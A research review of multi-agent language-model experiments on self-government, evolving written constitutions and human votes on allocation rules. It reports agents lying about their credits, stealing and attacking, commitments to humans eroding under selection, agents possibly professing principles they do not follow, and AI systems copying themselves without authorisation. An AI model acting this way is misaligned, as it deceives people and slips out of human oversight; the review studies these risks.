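*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studies five agents who share a fishery and can change their own rules. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round to avoid starving. Agents can propose laws, written as short computer programs, that limit catches, redistribute savings or expel a member. The simulation tests each proposal, shows voters a preview of its effects and enforces it if a majority agrees.

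Rehm ran eight models five times each in every condition. A run succeeded if the community lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75.0%, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could barely feed everyone, the rate was 5.0% with or without laws.

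In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable yield falls to 28 units, enough for four agents but not five. Moral rules then conflict in a way they do not in the usual commons games. A utilitarian would expel one member if that were the only way to save the other four, while a rights-based rule against expelling the innocent would forbid it. Rehm's measure of success favors expulsion, because it does not count an expelled member as having starved.

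Self-government alone raised success in this version only from 0% to 2.5%. Letting the models reason at length raised it to 27.5%, and all 11 successes involved removing members. Adding a shared reserve of 100 units also raised it to 27.5%, and ten communities kept all five members. The reserve could cover a shortfall of seven units a round for the whole game, so the agents rarely had to decide whom to expel.

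Agents often proposed expulsion but seldom voted for it when they could see the victim's name. To find out why, Rehm had models vote on versions of one law under controlled conditions. Only 8% of votes were in favour when the preview named the agent to be removed, compared with 55% when the removal would take effect in a later crisis. A difference remained even when voters were shown the full program.

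In another test, adding one sentence to the prompt raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Requiring due process reduced agents' support for expulsion more than telling them that the expelled agent would die. These votes show little sign of a settled utilitarian or rights-based principle. They also show that an assigned disposition can depend heavily on its exact wording.

### Five towns

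In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much larger world and varied the model instead of the moral instructions. Five towns of ten agents each ran for 15 days, with more than 40 places to visit and over 120 possible actions. Agents had to earn energy to stay alive and could pass laws with 70% of the vote. All agents received the same rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four.

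The table combines survival and confirmed deceptions from the paper with the crime totals in the company's own summary, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*:

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

A town's crime level did not predict whether its agents survived. Everyone survived in both the Claude town, which had no crime, and the Gemini town, which had the most. The Grok town destroyed itself in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents were almost entirely peaceful but died within a week because they did not do what they needed to survive.

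The Claude town also had the most confirmed deceptions. In nearly all of them, an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none when the town's accounts showed that it had some. This town would rank best on theft and violence but worst on honesty, although agents in the towns that died early had less time to lie.

Results from the mixed town suggest that an agent's conduct depends partly on its neighbours. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but in only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues think that the more law-abiding majority restrained them. Alternatively, Grok agents in their own town may often have been reacting to attacks by other Grok agents, and faced fewer attacks in the mixed town.

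The evidence for influence in the other direction is weaker. Emergence AI reports that Claude agents took up coercive tactics such as theft in the mixed town, but the paper lists only three offences by Claude agents in 8,168 actions, all by one agent. Agents running the same model also behaved differently. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 offences in the paper's breakdown of the mixed town, while the third committed three. The company gives a total of 352 offences, so these counts are uncertain. Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off, but by then seven of its ten agents had died.

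Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and say that the broad outcomes were consistent, but they report figures from only one representative run per town and decline to rank the models. The study provides even less basis for ranking moral theories. All 50 agents had the same rules, so no town was utilitarian, egalitarian or reciprocal, and the models differ in skill and training as well as in any moral leanings. The collapse of the GPT-5-mini town, for example, looks like a failure of competence. Comparing theories would require towns running the same model under different written principles, which is closer to the aim of experiments with revisable constitutions.

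## Written constitutions under competition

In these experiments, a constitution is a short list of principles that a language-model agent reads before each decision. Because it is ordinary text, a simulation can copy it to a new agent, have a model rewrite it, or delete it along with an agent that fails. The principles themselves are therefore subject to selection. Moral types also spread and died out in the hunter-gatherer world of Zhou and colleagues, but those types could not change, whereas rewriting can weaken a constitution one clause at a time.

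Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether concern for humans could survive this process in an economy that AI agents run by themselves. His agents are farmers who make beer, and the humans only receive whatever beer the farmers send them.

### The farming game

Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops. Each round has three stages:

1. Planting: each farm chooses between two seeds, which may differ in how much they yield.
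2. Trading: the program pairs each barley farm with a random hops farm. Each reads the other's constitution and accepts or refuses the trade. Beer needs both crops, so if either refuses, neither farm makes any.
3. Expansion: each farm decides how much of its beer to send to humans and invests the rest in growth.

Some farms then close, and existing farms compete for the vacant places. A farm's chance of winning a place is proportional to the beer it invested, and the new farm inherits the winner's constitution.

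Selection therefore works directly against sharing. Suppose 90% of farms send half their beer to humans, the rest send none, and every farm trades with every other. Each sharing farm invests half as much as each of the others, so the sharing farms get only 82% of the new places, and their proportion of the population keeps falling.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators earns more than a population of defectors. Here the farms get nothing back from the humans, so sharing doesn't help a population of them grow. Chassang points out that this makes the problem harder than the usual problem of enforcing norms in human groups, where punishing cheats can benefit the group that does it.

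The sharers' one advantage is that selfish farms need partners. If the sharers in the example refuse to trade with selfish farms, a sharer still finds a willing partner 90% of the time and invests half its beer, for an average of 0.45 units. A selfish farm invests everything but can trade only 10% of the time, for an average of 0.10 units, so the sharers now grow faster.

### Rules about other farms' rules

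Chassang reduces each constitution to a set of yes-or-no commitments and applies the replicator dynamics to find out which refusal rules last. Plain altruists, who share and trade with anyone, lose to selfish farms, as in the first example. Altruistic enforcers, who share but refuse to trade with farms that don't share, lose more slowly. When every farm is an enforcer, there is nobody to refuse, so a farm that drops its refusal clause is no worse off. Such farms can accumulate by chance, as unconditional cooperators do among tit-for-tat players. Selfish farms can then find trading partners again.

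A further clause could require farms to refuse anyone who trades with non-sharers. This protects the first refusal clause but leaves the new one unprotected. Chassang proves that farms can abandon any finite series of such clauses one by one, starting with the last, and that a population of selfish farms is evolutionarily stable.

Recursive enforcement closes this gap by adding a rule to trade only with farms that have all these rules, including this one. A farm that weakens any part of its constitution then loses its trading partners. Chassang calls farms with this rule altruistic norm enforcers and proves that they are evolutionarily stable, because a few invaders can trade only with one another.

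Their protection is limited, however, because selfish farms lead once they make up more than one third of the population. If their share is *u*, selfish farms invest an average of *u*, while norm enforcers that give away half their beer invest (1 − *u*)/2. Enforcers would have to exceed two thirds of the population to overturn a selfish one.

In a finite population where mutations keep occurring, this asymmetry determines the long-run outcome. Suppose there are ten farms, one is replaced at a time, and mutations are equally likely in both directions. By Chassang's formulas, one selfish mutant then has a 2.6% chance of taking over a population of norm enforcers, while one norm enforcer has a 0.005% chance of taking over a selfish population. If mutations are rare, the population is entirely selfish 99.8% of the time. Enforcers do even worse as the number of farms grows.

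Chassang's remedy is the pragmatic norm enforcer, which shares and refuses trade only when enough other farms do the same. The table uses thresholds that satisfy his theorem when full sharing means giving away half:

| Pragmatic share of population | Trades with selfish farms | Sends beer to humans | Average investment: pragmatic, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below one half | Yes | None | 1, 1 |
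| 60% | No | None | 0.6, 0.4 |
| 80% | No | Half | 0.4, 0.2 |

A pragmatic farm never grows more slowly than a selfish one. Chassang proves that, when mutations are rare, the population is entirely pragmatic at least half the time. For ten farms with these thresholds, the same kind of calculation puts that share at 94%, compared with 0.2% for norm enforcers.

The drawback is that pragmatic farms in a minority behave exactly like selfish ones, so the humans get nothing from them. Someone who considers sharing an unconditional duty would say that these farms survive by abandoning that duty whenever it becomes dangerous. The proof also assumes that a selfish constitution is as likely to mutate into a pragmatic one as the reverse. Chassang thinks this is probably optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it.

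### A hundred farms

Chassang then tested the rules on language-model agents, with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna making every decision. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, and all the farms began with the same constitution. He compared four, with 10 runs of each:

- The altruist returns at least half its beer to humans and avoids rotten seeds.
- The altruistic enforcer also rejects partners that do not commit to returning at least 40%.
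- The norm enforcer also rejects partners that lack a similar rule about whom they trade with.
- The pragmatic norm enforcer returns half its beer if its partner is committed to sharing and 30% otherwise. It applies the strict trading rules only if farms returned more than 40% of all beer in the previous round. Below that, it requires only that a partner return something.

The last constitution is more generous than the theory recommends, since it never tells a farm to stop sharing altogether.

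After each round, 40 farms closed and the model revised every constitution in light of that farm's latest results. A constitution could hold ten principles and was the farm's only memory, so notes about good seeds competed for space with commitments to humans. Each farm also had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of the ten slots from scratch. Chassang set these rates high to speed up evolution and reduce the cost. The results were:

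| Starting constitution | Beer sent to humans (%) | Total sent to humans | Total beer produced | Successful trades (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9 | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1 |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6 | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8 |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7 | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3 |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0 | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5 |

Norm enforcers sent humans a larger percentage than simple enforcers did, but of a smaller total, because they turned down so many trades. The amounts humans received from the two differed by far too little to rule out chance. Pragmatic enforcers sent about a quarter more than either, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The four constitutions ranked in the same order when Chassang repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

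Farms did not stay generous under any of the constitutions. If every farm had gone on trading and returning half its beer, humans would have received about 8,500 units, roughly twice what they got from the pragmatic farms. In the last 20 rounds, farms that started with any of the first three constitutions returned only about 6% of their beer. Many of their constitutions still mentioned humans, but the language had become weaker or conditional, or advice about seeds and growth had replaced it.

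It is unclear how much of this decline was due to selection, since random rewriting would have removed sharing clauses anyway. Each clause had a 2.5% chance of being overwritten each round, so only about 8% of the original sharing clauses would have lasted 100 rounds. If farms that lost the clause gave nothing, the average return over the run would have dropped from 50% to about 18% without any selection. The altruists' actual average was 14%. The 18% figure is a rough estimate, because the model could also restore or weaken a clause during the general revision.

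The comparison between constitutions is sounder because all four went through the same rewriting. But the pragmatic constitution mentions returning beer to humans in three of its five principles, and the altruist constitution mentions it in one of its two. Some of the pragmatic farms' advantage may come from this repetition, since the model still had other mentions to follow when a clause was lost.

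A run without selection would help to separate these effects. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included one in an experiment on agents that solve arithmetic problems. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, and their instructions were rewritten copies of a profitable agent's. When the market charged agents for the length of their output and did not penalize mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds. In the run without selection, the program removed agents at random and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, so rewriting alone could not explain the fall.

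Selection favoured short outputs, and this model does arithmetic badly when it does not write out its working. Selection therefore favoured wrong answers, although nobody had intended to reward them or told the agents what the market paid for. A commitment to humans could disappear from a constitution in the same indirect way, if the farms that use the space for something else grow fastest.

### Constitutions bred for a score

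In Chassang's economy, a constitution spreads if the farm that holds it grows. A designer can instead select constitutions by how well the whole society does under them. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a grid in two teams of three. The agents gathered materials for building projects, and could also attack and steal. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminated the agent that had contributed least.

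All six agents followed one constitution, and its score was

0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

A language model proposed changes to the constitutions, the program ran each new version, and the better ones served as the basis for further changes. Over 30 iterations, three separate populations of constitutions developed in parallel and occasionally exchanged their best members. The winner then faced three rivals in 10 runs each:

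| Constitution | Score | Productivity (%) | Turns spent on messages and gifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 0.000 | 26 | 10.2 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30 | 62.2 |
| Written by Claude in one attempt | 0.332 | 51 | 54.7 |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91 | 0.9 |

The evolved constitution's first rule is to immediately deposit any material the team needs. Agents told to be honest and helpful spent much of their time announcing where they were going, while agents with the evolved rules worked on the task. Kumar and colleagues conclude that specific instructions coordinate agents better than abstract principles do.

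That conclusion seems right for this game, but the comparison was uneven. The evolved rules came from repeated trials in the same game, while the human-written principles called for gathering and depositing materials but didn't specify when to deposit them or which to collect first. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without giving the scoring formula.

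The experiment also provides little evidence about rival moral theories. Kumar and colleagues describe the survival term as a Rawlsian concern for the worst-off, but the Overseer removed four of the six agents whatever the others did. Survival was 33% under every constitution except the one that encouraged sabotage. The human-written principles already prevented all conflict, so the evolved rules outscored them only on productivity, which measures total output. Most of the seven evolved rules concern logistics, and only two, on sharing surplus materials and not attacking first, resemble moral principles.

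Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, tested what happens to bred rules when conditions change. In a public goods game, they compared having no constitution with one that the agents wrote and voted on as they played, and with one bred in advance. The bred constitution told agents to contribute all ten tokens each round and to punish anyone who gave less. They bred it for a game in which each token in the pot became 1.5 tokens, then lowered that multiplier without changing the rules. The scores, from a similar formula, were:

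| Multiplier | No constitution | Voted on by agents | Bred in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At a multiplier of 0.75, every contribution loses a quarter of its value. Agents with the bred constitution kept contributing and punishing, and did worst of the three groups. Agents that wrote their own rules could see the multiplier and adjust.

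Niranjani and colleagues stress that breeding produced costly punishment, which the voting agents never proposed in 30 runs. The voting agents did adopt milder sanctions, such as a 5% penalty for low contributions. The model that bred the rules also had considerable help from its instructions, which explained how punishment worked and stated that full contribution was best for the group.

### Rival constitutions

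*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) evolved two constitutions against each other, so that agents faced opponents with different rules. Three "Blue" agents started with rules for contributing and punishing free riders, and three "Red" agents with rules for contributing little and lying about it. A program revised each side's constitution in turn for 30 generations. Blue's score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and Red's from 0.177 to 0.782.

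The scoring formula suggests that the two sides tied because both could score well at once, rather than because they fought to a draw. Each side gained points for using the common pot and lost points for free-riding among its own members, so Red could raise its score by giving up free-riding. Nobody could die in this game, so the maximum score under the published formula was 0.8, and both sides came close to it. (A score of 0.82 is reported for one other run, so the program may differ slightly from the formula.) When the researchers instead rewarded Red purely for lowering Blue's score, Blue averaged about 0.2.

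The researchers found a similar problem on the grid, where Blue used the seven evolved rules from the earlier study. When they scored Red only on its own performance, it became a second productive team and mostly left Blue alone. They then scored Red on its lead over Blue, but it still trailed in all 30 generations, by an average of 0.27. It trailed by 0.66 when attacks rarely worked without a nearby ally.

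That is weak evidence that the evolved constitution is robust. A hand-written 20-line program that walks to the nearest opponent and attacks killed every Blue agent by the eighth turn. The evolutionary search had failed to find this obvious strategy. This may be partly because the model revising Red's rules tended to add productive ones even when they earned nothing. A Red constitution that began as purely destructive became less so over time when each constitution was tested in only two games, but it stayed destructive when each was tested in five. The main results also come from single runs.

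### Reading a partner's principles

Information about the other side made a large difference in these contests. When both sides evolved but only Red's revisions could use a record of what everyone had done, Red led in 25 of 30 generations and finished 0.415 ahead. Chassang's enforcers depend on information even more, because they must recognise selfish partners to refuse them. In his model, every farm can read its partner's constitution before trading, and no farm can show a false one.

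Game theorists have studied a similar arrangement in which the players are computer programs that read each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains that such programs are in equilibrium when neither side would gain by replacing its own program after seeing the other's. Reading an opponent's code may not help much in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which analysing code was so unreliable that the top programs ignored their opponents' code. Language models can probably do better, and those in the 2025 study wrote programs that adapted to the code they read.

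An agent that reads a partner's constitution perfectly still learns only what is written in it. Chassang's enforcers check whether a partner has committed to sharing, not how much beer it sent last time. Selection would therefore favour constitutions that keep a generous-sounding promise but add exceptions to it. The problem would be worse outside the simulation, where an agent might publish one set of principles and act on another. Chassang notes that developers such as Anthropic publish much of what they want their models to follow, but that it is hard to verify whether a model applies these principles to every decision. He suggests that agents could judge partners by their observed choices instead. That would bring back disagreement among observers, which undermines cooperation in models of reputation.

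Refusing to trade also works only while agents need one another. If one company's agents could grow both crops, they would lose nothing when others refused to trade with them. Chassang accepts that this kind of enforcement cannot work if production becomes concentrated and integrated.

### Who decides what gets copied

The other decisive assumption is that success means replication. A farm that keeps more beer produces more copies of its constitution, and humans do not control the copying. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) draws on a distinction between "breeder" settings, where humans control which systems reproduce, and open "ecosystem" settings, where they do not. The experiments that bred constitutions for a score are breeder settings, and Chassang's farms are an ecosystem setting.

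Humans mostly control how AI systems are bred today. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will, at least initially, decide which systems receive computing resources and so which lines continue. *The Selfish Machine* argues that natural selection among AI systems would be gravely dangerous if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that this prospect is nearer than *The Selfish Machine* suggests, since AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation in experiments. They add that breeding is also unsafe, because breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

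If humans keep some control over replication, AI systems can benefit from sharing with them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model AI systems that use the same technology and can therefore all fail at once. Humans then help to restore them, and may favour those that have been useful. A line of systems that uses resources to help humans grows more slowly in normal times but recovers better from a disaster, so selection can favour some helpfulness even if other AI systems don't enforce it.

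This protection can also erode. It requires humans to tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones with reasonable accuracy, and it weakens as systems learn to restore themselves. A growing AI population also spreads limited human help more thinly. Humans face their own social dilemma, because judging AI systems takes effort and everyone benefits when someone else does it. Lo and Zhao find that when those benefits are shared equally, selection favours humans who do not make the effort.

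## Experiments in which people judge rival allocation rules

The humans in Chassang's economy only receive beer and do not judge whether half would be a fair share. A simulated society cannot provide that judgment, because its agents have no opinion of the rule they live under. Some researchers have therefore had people play for money under rival rules and recorded which rules they chose and how they behaved.

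### Voting on how to share a fund

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used a public goods game in which some players start richer than others. In each of ten rounds, one "head" player receives 10 coins and three "tail" players each receive the same amount, somewhere from 2 to 10. Everyone decides how much to put into a fund, which grows by 60% before a redistribution rule divides it. The researchers began with three rules:

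- Strict egalitarian: everyone gets an equal share.
- Libertarian: each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
- Liberal egalitarian: shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players put in, so giving 1 coin out of 2 counts the same as giving 5 out of 10.

The libertarian rule is the closest of the three to a rights-based rule, since no part of a player's contribution goes to anyone else. Suppose the tail players have 2 coins each and contribute both. The table shows what the head player and each tail player then hold at the end of the round:

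| Rule | Head player gives everything | Head player gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.4 and 6.4 | 12.4 and 2.4 |
| Libertarian | 16 and 3.2 | 10 and 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 6.4 and 6.4 | 10 and 3.2 |

Under both egalitarian rules, the head player does better by contributing nothing, though under the liberal egalitarian rule this is true only while the tail players have 5 coins or fewer each. Contributing nothing leaves the tail players with at most half of what they could have had. In a first experiment with 756 people, head players contributed less under the liberal egalitarian rule when the tail players were poorer.

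To find a more popular rule, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most simulated votes. New groups of four people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use in a final paid game. A rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting insincerely.

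| Rival | Voters | Share for the AI's rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2 |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5 |
| A rule trained on self-interested simulated players | 736 | 57.2 |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4 |

(The paper gives 2,508 players for the first three comparisons, although their votes add up to 3,260.)

The AI's winning rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it punished free riders by returning almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. It rewarded poorer players for giving a large part of the little they had. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule as a compromise between taking too much from the richest player, which makes that player stop contributing, and a free market, which benefits only a minority.

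The AI's lead over the plain liberal egalitarian rule was small and vanished in the most unequal games, where it got 47.4% of the vote. When everyone had 10 coins, it got 64.5%. The liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical in that case, and both already make full contribution the best choice. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that the AI over-rewarded contributions there so that players, who had to work out each rule from experience, would learn to contribute sooner. That advantage would matter less in a longer game.

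The rule trained on self-interested players paid out mostly to the three tail players, who were enough to form a majority. The head player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off. The power to withhold money protected this rich minority, but a minority with nothing to withhold would not have had that protection.

The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They were more reluctant than the AI to give the head player a low payout, and they rewarded tail players too little for generous contributions.

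These votes are only partly moral judgments. The best predictor of a person's vote was how much each rule had paid them relative to their starting coins. Poorer players also outnumbered richer ones by three to one in every unequal game, which favours a rule that helps the poor. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could let a majority override a minority, but consider this less serious because the disadvantaged usually outnumber the advantaged in real societies too. A game with three rich players and one poor one would have been a harder test.

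### A high total and a rule people like

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, replaced votes with a utilitarian aim. They trained an AI manager to maximise the total that players took home from a shared pool. The manager divides up to 200 units among four players each round, and whatever they return grows by 40%. In the first experiment, 640 people played for up to 40 rounds under one of four rules:

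| How the manager divides the pool | Games that lasted with all four players active (%) | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5 | About 0.1 |
| In proportion to what players last returned | 0 | Just under 0.4 |
| Half by each method | 30 | About 0.1 |
| Learned by the AI | About 36 | Just over 0.2 |

Proportional division kept 60% of games going, but never with all four players, because anyone who returned nothing once got nothing from then on. The AI also cut off players who returned nothing, but typically let them back in after one to five rounds, much as generous tit-for-tat resumes cooperation after a defection. Players under the AI took home far more in total than those under any other rule, as in simulated games.

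The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates the AI's. It divides the pool almost entirely in proportion to past returns until the pool is nearly full, and then shifts toward equal shares. When the pool is 90% full, the rule divides only a tenth of it equally, and at 97% it divides about half equally. When they compared this rule with a retrained AI manager, the AI produced a higher total but more inequality. The players clearly preferred the simple rule and rated it fairer and easier to understand.

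The rule that did best by the utilitarian criterion was therefore not the one players preferred. However, players under the simple rule had read an explanation of how it worked, while those under the AI had read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Players may have liked knowing how the simple rule worked as much as they liked the rule itself.

### Choosing without knowing one's position

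Rawls proposed that people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in society, to stop them from favouring themselves. He argued that they would give priority to the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would instead maximise the overall return.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this with a tree-harvesting task. Each participant belonged to a group of four whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and chose a principle for an AI assistant. It could either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the densest fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others did not. The last column compares the odds of choosing to help the worst-off behind the veil with the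 odds among participants who knew their field:

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Live video game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

For example, an odds ratio of 2.6 would raise a 40% share to 63%. The first study's estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 37.6, so the two largest studies probably give the best idea of the effect. In the fifth study, participants saw charts of the outcomes but no description of either principle. The veil may therefore work partly through words such as "most disadvantaged", although a study of this size could also have missed a moderate effect.

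After the harvest, the researchers assigned each participant to a random field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In study 2, some participants' first choice had benefited them but would no longer do so. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept that choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Of those who had chosen to collect the most trees, only 29% kept that choice if they had made it from behind the veil, and 33% if they had known their position.

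Weidinger and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people continue to endorse what they choose behind the veil. Self-interest is probably a simpler explanation for part of the gap. The informed participants in this comparison had sparse fields when they first chose to help the worst-off, so many of them may have been helping themselves. They would then switch when their position improved, even if the veil had no lasting effect on anyone. The second choice was also hypothetical, and the difference in whether people kept to their choice was not significant among those who knew the other players were bots.

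People behind the veil may care about fairness, or they may be insuring themselves against a bad field. In study 1, mentioning fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, against 6.5% for attitudes to risk. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and it is easy to explain a decision to help the disadvantaged by calling it fair. The veil also had an effect in study 4, where the participant was the only human who could benefit, and that result fits insurance at least as well as fairness.

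Participants could choose only between helping the worst-off and maximising the total, so they could not choose a principle that guaranteed everyone a minimum and maximised the total above it. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer that used a longer procedure. Students in 34 groups of five ranked several principles, tried them out for money, and then discussed them to try to reach unanimous agreement on one. Weidinger and colleagues report that Frohlich's experiments found support for hybrid principles that combine a guaranteed minimum with maximisation. The veil results are therefore good evidence that people prefer helping the worst-off to pure maximisation, but not that they would give the worst-off absolute priority.

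### How people treat agents that follow a rule

People also reveal something about a rule by how they treat an agent that follows it. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a program that always cooperated, always defected, moved at random or played tit-for-tat. Some participants knew they were playing with a bot, while others believed it was a person. Everyone then played ten rounds with a real person.

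Participants cooperated less when they knew their partner was a bot, and over time they exploited an always-cooperating bot more than a supposed human who behaved identically. Their first partner's rule also affected how they treated the next person. Compared with people whose first partner had moved at random, those who had played against tit-for-tat had 3.1 times the odds of cooperating in the first experiment and 1.9 times in the second. For those whose first partner had always cooperated, the odds were 1.9 and 1.6 times as high. The estimates were higher for tit-for-tat, but the margins of error overlap. In the second experiment, both effects faded within about five rounds.

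A single agent's rule may make little difference in a larger group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 people play a public goods game in groups of three humans and one bot. The bot gave all 100 of its tokens each round, gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Whichever rule the bot followed, contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. Calling the bot an AI rather than a human changed contributions by less than 5 tokens.

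Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell who gave generously and who free-rode. The statistical comparison of the three rules also controlled for what the other members, presumably including the bot, had given in the previous round. This removes the main way the bot's rule could have influenced anyone. The raw averages were also similar across the rules, but the study is better evidence about the label than about the rules.

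In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Nobody had assigned the model a rule, but tit-for-tat described its play best. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without communication and in 84% when they could chat with the model before each game. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85%, about 8 percentage points above the rate with a human partner under the same conditions.

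Self-interest could explain much of this cooperation. The payoffs were 37 for exploiting a cooperator, 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Against tit-for-tat, a person who always cooperates can expect 150 points per game, compared with 105 for someone who always defects. Cooperation was therefore the best policy from the start, and talking to the model probably helped people realise this.

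When players could chat before every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat against a human and unconditional cooperation against the AI, each at 40%. Anwar and Georgalos caution that the two strategies are hard to tell apart when defections are so rare. If people do stop checking whether an AI partner reciprocates, an AI that later began to exploit them would meet less resistance than a human would.

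### Popular rules and justified rules

These experiments involved small sums. Participants in the voting study earned up to £8, and the harvest bonus in the veil studies was £1.50. People who give up a little money for strangers might choose differently if the rule governed their salaries. The players in the voting and shared-pool experiments came from online platforms in Britain and the United States, and may not represent even those countries' populations well.

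Short games also give people little time to discover how a rule works. When 80 groups played three shared-pool games in a row, total earnings rose from game to game under a learned manager and fell under proportional division. People could therefore have voted differently after the third game than after the first. Tacchetti and colleagues add that people who know their behaviour will shape a rule may try to manipulate it, and that voting alone leaves out the deliberation and institutions that democracies depend on.

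Better experiments could address these problems, but a popular rule could still be unjust. In the voting study, the AI's rule returned almost nothing to people who kept more than half their coins. That seems reasonable in this game, where everyone could afford to contribute. If some people needed all their coins for medicine, a majority might still vote for the rule, but the vote would not show that it treated the sick fairly.

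The veil of ignorance partly answers this objection, because whoever chooses the rule might turn out to be sick, but only if the experimenter includes being sick among the possible positions. The answer also depends on the philosophical claim that a principle is fair if people would choose it without knowing their own place. Weidinger and colleagues accept that their data cannot settle this kind of question. Someone who agrees with Rawls has reason to give their participants' choices moral weight, but those who think people have rights that no choice can override will treat the choices only as a record of preferences.

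## Whether results survive a change of game, partner or model

The voters and harvesters in those experiments each judged rules in one small game. Most simulated results also come from one game, one set of partners and one program. In the laboratory, researchers can test how widely a result applies by keeping the same agents and changing one thing around them. A rule that fails when only the payoffs change is unlikely to work in real institutions, which differ from the original game in many more ways.

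### Moral training in one game, tested in others

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, by training the finished model further on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were again 3, 0, 4 and 1, and the partner in the main runs was tit-for-tat. The prompt called the two moves "action1" and "action2" to keep the model from recalling what it had read about the game. Separate copies learned from the team's earlier selfish, utilitarian and deontological rewards, with the penalty for betraying a cooperator reduced from 5 to 3. A fourth, "combined" copy was rewarded with its own payoff minus the same penalty.

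The selfish model learned to defect and the utilitarian one learned to cooperate. The deontological and combined models almost stopped betraying cooperators, although the combined model still defected about half the time overall. When the researchers switched selfish models to a moral reward halfway through training, those models played later tests much like models trained on the moral reward alone.

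Tennant and colleagues then had each model play a partner that moved at random, in the prisoner's dilemma and four other games. They renamed the moves "action3" and "action4". The new games were chicken; the stag hunt; Bach or Stravinsky, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes; and Defective Coordination, where the highest total payoff requires the move that counts as defection.

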